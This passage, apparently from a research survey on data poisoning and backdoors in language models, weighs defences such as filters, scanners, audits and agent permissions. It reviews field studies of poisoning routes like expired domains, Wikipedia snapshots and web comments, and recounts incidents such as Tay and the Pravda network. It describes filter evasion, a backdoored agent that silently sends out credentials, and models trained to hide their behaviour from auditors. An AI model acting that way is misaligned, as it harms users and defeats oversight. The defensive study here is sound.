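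RONI also depends on a single message having a measurable effect, which is plausible when the training set has 100 messages. In a language model's pretraining data, one document changes almost nothing. Souly and colleagues' backdoor didn't appear even with 100 poisoned documents, so a test that added suspicious documents one at a time would have accepted all of them. Retraining the model for each document would also take too much compute to be feasible.

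### Filters and the attacks made for them

An approach that needs less computation is to discard training examples that look unusual, without measuring their effect on the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. One removed examples far from the average of their class, and another removed examples that the model fitted badly after a first round of training.

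None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these five filters, so all five would have looked like good defences if testing had stopped there. The researchers then designed new attacks to get past the same filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a linear classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron email and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with the filters running. Their attacker knew the clean training data and the test data, which a real attacker might not, so the damage in practice could be smaller.

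Older attacks are easy to filter because their designers had no reason to hide the poison, so testing a defence on them mainly measures how conspicuous the attacks are. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that outlier filters rely on poisoned examples lying far from clean ones, and that an attacker who knows this can evade them.

Language models can now read training data and judge its content. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on datasets of short, ordinary-looking answers that made a model favour a chosen country, person or religion. Two filters, one that counted words and one that used a language model as a judge, caught 100% of an older attack that inserted an odd word. On the new datasets, no version of either filter caught more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. Without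 that description, the judge flagged more of a clean dataset (7.8%) than of any poisoned one (at most 1.2%).

Filtering barely affected the trained models. GPT-4.1 trained on the data favouring the United Kingdom named the country as a favourite in 50% of answers when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data, and in 56% when they had filtered the data with the informed judge. Six other defences, such as having another model paraphrase every answer, also failed to stop the attack reliably.

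These experiments usually poisoned the entire dataset, and the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack therefore suits a malicious data supplier much better than someone who can plant a few hundred web pages. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

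### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and that an attacker plants 10,000. The filter has to leave fewer than 250, so it must catch more than 97.5% of them. In general, if an attack needs *n* documents and the attacker plants *m*, the filter must catch more than

1 − *n*/*m*

of the poison. With 100,000 planted documents, that is 99.75%. A harder attack gives the defender more room. If the behaviour needs 2,500 documents, catching just over 75% of the 10,000 is enough.

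False alarms can make a filter impractical even if it catches every poisoned document. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains about six billion documents of 1,680 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents discards about 60 million of them, or 100 billion tokens, as much text as Hu and colleagues used to train each of their main models. If the set contains 10,000 poisoned documents and the filter catches them all, only about one flagged document in 6,000 is poisoned. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 500 people.

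A developer may decide to discard all 60 million without reading them. Losing a random 1% of the text would hardly matter, but a filter's false alarms are likely to be concentrated in unusual material, such as rare languages or technical writing, which may be hard to replace.

Two filters can do much better than one. If each independently catches 90% of the poison, the first leaves 1,000 of 10,000 poisoned documents and the second leaves 100, too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. Together the filters discard nearly 2% of the clean text. But if both filters miss the same documents, 1,000 remain and the attack succeeds. An attacker who can guess which kinds of filter the developer uses will try to write documents that all of them miss.

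Inspecting a random sample cannot replace filtering the whole dataset, because the sample may contain no poisoned examples if they are rare. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several poisoned fine-tuning sets. The model identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three in a sample of 100, though more of the conversations it rated most suspicious were then unpoisoned. In the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned share was 0.00016%, so a sample of 100 documents would have about a 0.016% chance of containing any poisoned documents.

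In a provenance check, the developer records where each document came from, compares a digital fingerprint of each file with the one taken when it was first checked, and can limit how much any single source contributes. With a limit of 10 documents per source, someone who needs 250 must control at least 25 sources. Subtle wording doesn't help the attacker, because these checks don't judge content. However, fingerprints only reveal later changes, so they don't protect against a page that was poisoned from the start, and a limit per website achieves little if the attacker can cheaply open more websites.

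### Changing the training procedure

Robust training methods are designed to limit the influence of poison that gets into the training data. Partition-and-vote training does this by using each example to train only one of many models. Training with a robust loss uses a single model but caps how much any one example can affect it, or ignores the examples that fit worst.

Ignoring the worst-fitting examples can fail when the poison outnumbers the honest examples it contradicts. In the toy intrusion detector, eleven false "benign" connections contradicted ten real attacks. If the training procedure leaves out the ten examples that each threshold fits worst, a threshold of 30 still gets one of the eleven false examples wrong. A threshold of 50 gets only the ten real attacks wrong, so leaving those out brings its loss to zero. The procedure therefore chooses 50 and discards the real attacks as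 outliers.

Robust methods can still help when the attacker relies on extreme values. Nelson replaced the network detector that an attacker had corrupted with spurious traffic. The new detector, Antidote, modelled normal traffic using a method less sensitive to extreme data. The two detectors performed about equally well on clean data. When the attacker increased traffic by 10%, the original became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while Antidote became only slightly worse.

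Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on complicated classifiers, can make poisoning more damaging, although it looks like another way to limit the influence of individual examples. A heavily penalised classifier is less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples as exceptions, so those examples can distort its answers on other inputs.

Developers can also continue training a poisoned model on clean data to try to remove the poison's effects. As the language-model experiments showed, this works best when they know which behaviour to train against. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity in ways that encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well regardless. In the models tested,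 this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training, however, doesn't dependably remove the effects of poisoning.

### Scanning a finished model

Many organisations use models that someone else trained and never see the training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up a programme called TrojAI to help them find backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme.

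Teams submitted detectors that the organisers ran on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The organisers measured the chance that a detector scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This chance is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In one test on language models, four teams each had a detector that reached 1.

Every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5. Weaker backdoors don't always cause such a large drop. In an earlier test, on models that answered questions about a text, they typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. But the larger drop is a serious problem for detecting backdoors like the strongest one in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which worked on about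 half of single tries.

Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved much like backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved, and that traditional detection methods are no longer adequate for large language models.

Less than two weeks after that report, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described a scanner for language models whose parameters are public. The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

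1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally begin a turn in a conversation and collects the text it produces. Fragments of the poisoned training data, including the trigger, often appear in this text.
2. It picks out short strings from the fragments as possible triggers.
3. It puts each string into ordinary prompts and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
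4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they show these signs.

An exact match to the trigger usually isn't necessary, because part of it often activates the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them.

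Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and warns that it works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised some of the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it.

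Their own method needs no memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The two models' internal activity should then differ when a prompt triggers the backdoor.

For eight backdoors, prompts with the trigger produced differences between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. But a defender doesn't have the trigger and can only look for something odd in related prompts. Those gave a weaker signal, which for two of the eight backdoors was less than one standard deviation above average. The researchers also deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers in their test prompts, on the grounds that any large collection would contain some.

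This detector did face an adaptive attacker, who trained the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. The attacker couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This was only one kind of adaptive attack, but it was a better test than most detectors have had.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that reads a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. With the ranking rule fixed in advance, Khilar tried the scanner on newly designed triggers in two small language models, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It did worse on eight models trained to evade the scan. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, so the evidence remained in the parameters,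 but the scanner's rule for choosing among candidates no longer ranked it first overall.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features, and reports features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off a feature that detects the trigger didn't always stop the behaviour, although turning off certain others could. The researchers already knew the trigger, so this is a way to study a backdoor after finding it. The TrojAI evaluators had tried something similar on a different language model and couldn't identify a backdoor feature, even though they knew the trigger word.

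### Questioning the model

An auditor can also talk to a model and look for suspicious behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and gave up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

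The agent was right in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful tool. That tool used another model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

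Narrow triggers make questioning much less effective. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions in favour of a particular politician, but only when users already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never exposed the behaviour with any of five questioning techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, the highest success rate for any model was 17%.

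### Limiting what an agent can do

If a backdoor survives these defences, the developer can still prevent some of the harm. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need permission to delete files or send data to unknown addresses. A sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access, limits the damage from anything the agent runs. The system can also ask a person to confirm actions that the agent needs to take but that would be harmful if wrong, such as payments.

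The backdoor in *SilentCall* shows why these controls have to apply to the agent's actions rather than its answers. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agent added a command that sent out passwords or similar credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that the agent never mentioned it in its reply. A user reading the replies would have seen nothing wrong, but software that monitored the agent's commands could catch the extra one without access to the training data or the model's parameters.

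An attacker can try to evade monitoring by disguising the command. *SilentCall* cites a related attack that hid stolen information in what looked like ordinary search requests, and two guardrail programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it. Defenders can also monitor the model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues trained simple detectors called linear probes on 40 backdoored language models and measured them on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The probes averaged 0.998 when the backdoor's output came immediately after the trigger but 0.865 when it could come later. They had learned from examples of the trigger, which most defenders won't have.

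The more often an attack is attempted, the more likely an imperfect check is to miss one. Suppose an agent produces a harmful command half the time it encounters a trigger, and a person reviewing its commands misses one harmful command in 100. Each encounter then has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and the chance of harm at least once in 32 independent encounters is about 15%. A firm restriction doesn't have this weakness, because an agent without access to the passwords can't send them however often it tries.

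Restrictions of this kind work whether the harmful command comes from poisoned training data, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. They can't help when the model's answer itself is harmful. For example, a spam filter has to be able to block mail, and a chatbot that quietly recommends one company's products uses only its normal abilities.

### Layers and adaptive attackers

Defenders have advantages that tests of single defences leave out. In the 2006 game, the defender chooses a learning procedure and the attacker responds. But a developer who scans the model after training gets another move, when the attacker can no longer change the poison. Someone who plants a poisoned web page today has to get past filters and scanners that may not exist yet, and a developer who keeps the data and the model can check them again whenever a better tool appears.

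Access to both also makes each more informative. If a scanner recovers a likely trigger, the developer can search the training data for it, remove every document that contains it and retrain. An outsider who can only add data is also weaker than the attackers in some of the scanner tests. Haselhorst and colleagues' adaptive attacker, for example, changed the training objective, which an outsider cannot do by adding data.

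Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. Koh and colleagues' attacks could get past a broad range of outlier filters at once, so adding more filters of the same kind would probably have achieved little. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, though the results on held-back data varied. These tests used unfamiliar backdoors, but nobody had designed them to beat the combined detectors.

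Draganov and colleagues came closer to testing separate layers, by auditing models trained on poison that their filters couldn't remove. Asking a model simple questions, such as what its favourite thing was, raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of models with the plain version of the attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when a trigger controlled the behaviour. The attackers had prepared for the filters but not for the questions, so even the result on the plain version may not hold once attackers prepare for questioning too.

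None of these studies tested filtering, scanning and restricted permissions together against a single adaptive attacker. Multiplying the separate failure rates is no substitute for that test. A filter that misses 10% of attacks and a scanner that misses 12% would together miss 1.2% if their failures were independent, but an attacker who knows about both will look for an attack that both miss. Backdoors with varied output are an obvious place to start, since Microsoft's scanner already has trouble with them.

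## Field studies of whether outsiders can reach training data

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider has to place it where a developer will collect data, keep it there until the developer collects it, and get it past the developer's filters. If any of these steps fails, the attack fails, however few documents a backdoor needs.

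Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had assumed outsiders can reach training data, and set out to measure that access. They studied datasets that consist of lists of web addresses and collections that are copied at predictable times.

### Lists of web addresses

Large image datasets are often too big, or legally too risky, to distribute directly, so their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses and captions for the images. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, possibly years later, by which time the images may have changed.

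An attacker can change training data without breaking into a website, because domain names are rented and anyone can register one once its owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and what they would cost. The table shows five of the ten datasets, and its last two columns give minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
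|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the list of image URLs, and some domains had expired by the time they finished.

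To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers registered six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and little else there, which excluded ordinary web crawlers. They found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They didn't poison any of them. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, and each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

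They tested the effect of an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M instead. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000. The simulated attacker could not change any captions. A model trained on the altered dataset gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target images, and a content filter built on this kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsuitable.

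In practice this attacker adds examples, although strictly speaking they alter existing entries. A developer who downloads the list after a domain has expired would otherwise get nothing from that domain's addresses.

Maintainers can prevent the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, so that developers can discard any file that has changed at all. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six of the datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

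Hash checks reject many harmless images because websites often resize or re-encode their images for reasons unrelated to any attack. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose the other 1.8 million. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

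The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked them. Both points seem fair. The weakness is easy to fix in principle, but a developer who fixes it may end up with much less data.

### Copies of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a malicious edit is live when an article is copied, it stays in that copy even after an editor removes it from the website.

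Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied to within about half an hour. They also examined how long bad edits lasted over an 18-month period, and about 32% of the reversals they identified came more than an hour after the edit. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copied versions of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

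That figure assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article once and that Wikipedia doesn't intervene. The researchers concede that editing limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale. A smaller attack is more plausible. If 6.5% of edits make it into the copy, an attacker who wants 250 altered articles in it would need to attempt about 3,800 edits.

The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so they estimated how long edits survive from those that other people had noticed and reversed. A false claim that looks like a routine correction might last much longer than ordinary vandalism.

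Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Datasets in languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

The paper proposes two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors reverse a malicious edit after the average 2.5 hours, this would protect about 89.5% of articles. Or Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither remedy helps if nobody recognises the edit as malicious.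 Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

### Wikipedia's share of a training set

Later papers used the 6.5% estimate to work out how much of a language model's training data an attacker could alter. Zhang and colleagues took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of Dolma, the pretraining dataset for the OLMo family of open models, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset. Souly and colleagues repeated this figure.

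The figure appears to be about 30 times too high. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. The later calculation seems to have read 4.3 billion tokens as 4.3%. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would control about 0.009% of Dolma. Even that may be too high, because the 6.5% was originally a share of articles, but both later papers treat it as a share of tokens, and an edit may change only one sentence of an article.

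The correction matters for Zhang and colleagues' argument that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the data, the share used in their main experiments. An attacker would have to replace about 70% of Wikipedia's text to poison 0.1% of Dolma through Wikipedia alone. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack needed only 0.001% of the data, which is within the corrected limit. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, the share of the data hardly matters, since 6.5% of the 6.2 million encyclopedia documents in Dolma is about 400,000.

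Wikipedia makes up even less of some newer datasets. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that Wikipedia is 0.04% of Dolma 3 Mix, a successor to Dolma. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training because they consider it high-quality, and this repetition increases its influence. Still, most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Outsiders can get their content into the archive by publishing it on the web, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding content from a pro-Kremlin propaganda network there. But developers discard most of what they take from the archive. Soldaini and colleagues removed 84.2% of the material by size in the first stage of processing for Dolma.

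Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text would survive this process if an attacker planted it in comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. The last column of the table applies the resulting survival rates to a million crawled pages.

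| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues note that this is higher than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the pages left after filtering. Filtering removes most pages, so comments could make up more than 0.13% of the final dataset.

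The filters did little to detect the poison itself. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate. Both results make sense if passing the filters depends mostly on the rest of the page.

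At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would have to try only about 6,300. But in another count in the same paper, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. Some sites also have protection against automated posting that isn't visible in a stored page. The true effort could therefore be well above or below the paper's estimate.

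Graf and colleagues chose 250 as their example because of Souly and colleagues' result, but a comment is much shorter than the documents in those experiments. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, or 3% as many as the 250 documents. Neither study shows that 250 comments are enough to plant a backdoor.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. In a test, only 1.2% of planted gibberish examples survived the rewriting, so it would probably stop the attack that succeeded with 250 documents. But plain claims that one product or company was better than another survived 65.3% of the time.

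The researchers therefore used such claims to test whether planted comments affect a finished model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. When the planted text was not labelled as a question and answer, no increase remained in the largest model after fine-tuning.

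Even that small effect would take many comments in a large training set. Poisoning 0.1% of ten trillion tokens requires 200 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. At the measured survival rates, the attacker would have to post about five billion comments, all on pages that accept them. Poisoning 0.001%, the lowest share tested, would still require posting about 50 million. Comments are therefore a more plausible route for attacks that need a small, fixed number of examples than for those that need a share of the data.

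Advertisements were not a practical route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because websites load most adverts after the page itself. They then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser and still found no advertiser's text that a crawler could extract.

Developers could remove comments before training, or filter them separately from the main text. They could also compare copies of the same page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners can require accounts, limit how quickly people post, and moderate comments. Of the pages with comments, 85.2% used WordPress, a program for running websites, so making its default settings safer could protect a large part of the web.

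All these survival rates come from one public set of filters and one archive. Companies that build the largest models may crawl different pages and filter them more or less strictly.

### Fine-tuning data and finished models

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so developers can inspect them more closely. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes them harder for an attacker to reach, since companies often check their private post-training data by hand. But many developers also use public datasets that strangers assembled.

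ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an experiment in which researchers put poisoned examples directly into an agent's fine-tuning data. ServiceNow suggests that a real attacker could do this by contributing to an open dataset that developers trust. The experiment tested the poison's effects but not whether an attacker could get it into training data this way. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often maintainers accept harmful contributions and how many developers then train on them.

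*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, which other developers may download and train further. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the original training data, anyone who builds on the checkpoint may inherit it without seeing that data.

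An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes editing fewer than ten neurons to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, one with a hidden harmful behaviour. It reports that frontier AI agents can detect such edits. The attack uses no training data, so hashes and filters for datasets wouldn't stop it. A hash of the checkpoint would reveal only edits made after publication.

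Contractors are another possible route, because companies often pay outside firms for fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate these firms, but note that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning the public web. A contractor can write both the question and the answer, and so has more control than someone who can only comment on a web page. They may also know what the company's reviewers look for.

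Developers who train on users' ratings of a model's answers let outsiders add to the training data more directly. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning preference data in experiments, but these experiments don't show how many ratings an outsider could get into a company's training set. To reach the 5% or so that a universal backdoor seemed to require in earlier experiments, an outsider would have to add about 53,000 ratings to a million honest ones. A company can limit how many ratings it uses from each account, but this has the same weakness as a limit per website if new accounts are easy to get.

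Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model. This would make it harder for insiders or hackers to add examples unnoticed. Like other provenance checks, it would not keep out a web page or a contractor's answer that was poisoned from the start, but if the company later discovered a backdoor, the record could help trace it to its source.

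## Incidents, surveys and official assessments

Outsiders can get data into training sets, but that doesn't mean anyone has poisoned a real system this way. Confirming a case requires evidence that an attacker's data entered training, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that someone intended the change. As of December 2026, none of the best-known cases clearly meets all three conditions.

| Case | Did the data enter training? | Did it change the model? | Was the change intended? |
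|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Probably | Probably, to an unknown extent | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Pravda network, since 2023 | It reached an archive that developers use | Not shown | Probably |
| Nightshade, since 2024 | Not shown | Only in experiments | Yes |
| Grok 4's "!Pliny" trigger, 2025 | Suspected | Suspected | Doubtful |
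| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |

Lists of incidents often include experiments. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists four cases: Tay, the Pravda network, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image datasets, and the poisoning of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The Wikipedia and LAION example appears to be a study by Carlini and colleagues, who edited nothing on Wikipedia and poisoned only their own copy of LAION. The warfarin case was also an academic experiment. Both are evidence of what an attacker could do, but neither involved a real attacker or victim.

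### Tay and Gmail's spam filter

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and other services. In less than a day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations, so any hostile message could have become training data. But users also discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me". A program can do that without learning anything, so posts produced this way are not evidence of poisoning.

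Some of Tay's other replies are better evidence. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". Nobody had told it to repeat that, so it may have learned the association from hostile users or from text that Microsoft used before the release. To find out, Microsoft would have had to put the same question to a copy of Tay that had never talked to the public. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but didn't explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016).

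Spammers have a clearer motive than the people who taunted Tay, because a weaker filter earns them money. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, says that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

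These attempts were data injection, since the spammers supplied new messages along with false labels. One of Nelson's attacks on SpamBayes depended on a careless recipient leaving the attack messages unmarked. These attempts avoided that weakness, because a spammer who controls enough email accounts can also label the messages.

Bursztein doesn't say whether the Gmail filter changed. He recommends limiting how many training examples any user or internet address can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of known messages before launch. If a limit on contributions stopped the false reports, few of them entered training, but if a test before launch stopped them, they may have corrupted a classifier that no customer ever used. Either way, his account is good evidence that attackers attempt injection for profit, but not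 of how often they succeed.

Bursztein also counts an attack on app ratings as poisoning. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. False ratings lower an average even if no model is trained on them, so this case would meet the definition used here only if the app stores had trained a model on the ratings.

### Planted text that a chatbot looks up

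Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false answer may come from a page found in that search rather than from the training data. Journalists often call both cases poisoning.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because a developer could hardly have collected the page, trained a large model on it and released that model within a day.

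The same explanation fits an episode in June 2026, when members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted false reports that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated them for a time. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says DuckDuckGo's model absorbed the claim, but an AI summary of search results can repeat a false post without the model being trained on it. By August the summary no longer made the claim. Reddit took no action against the group, which it considered clearly satirical.

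Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies use similar methods to get chatbots to mention their brands, and that whether this counts as poisoning may depend on one's perspective. Intent is hard to judge from the text alone, because a flattering product review might be an honest opinion, an advertisement aimed at people, or an attempt to influence the next model.

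Investigators with enough access can test whether a false claim came from a model's training data or from web search. They can turn off search and ask the question again, or ask a model whose training ended before the suspect text appeared. If the model still makes the false claim without search, comparing models trained before and after the text appeared would give some evidence about the cause. Proof would require training another model without the text, which in practice only the developer can do.

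### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, the network then had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites mainly collect content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

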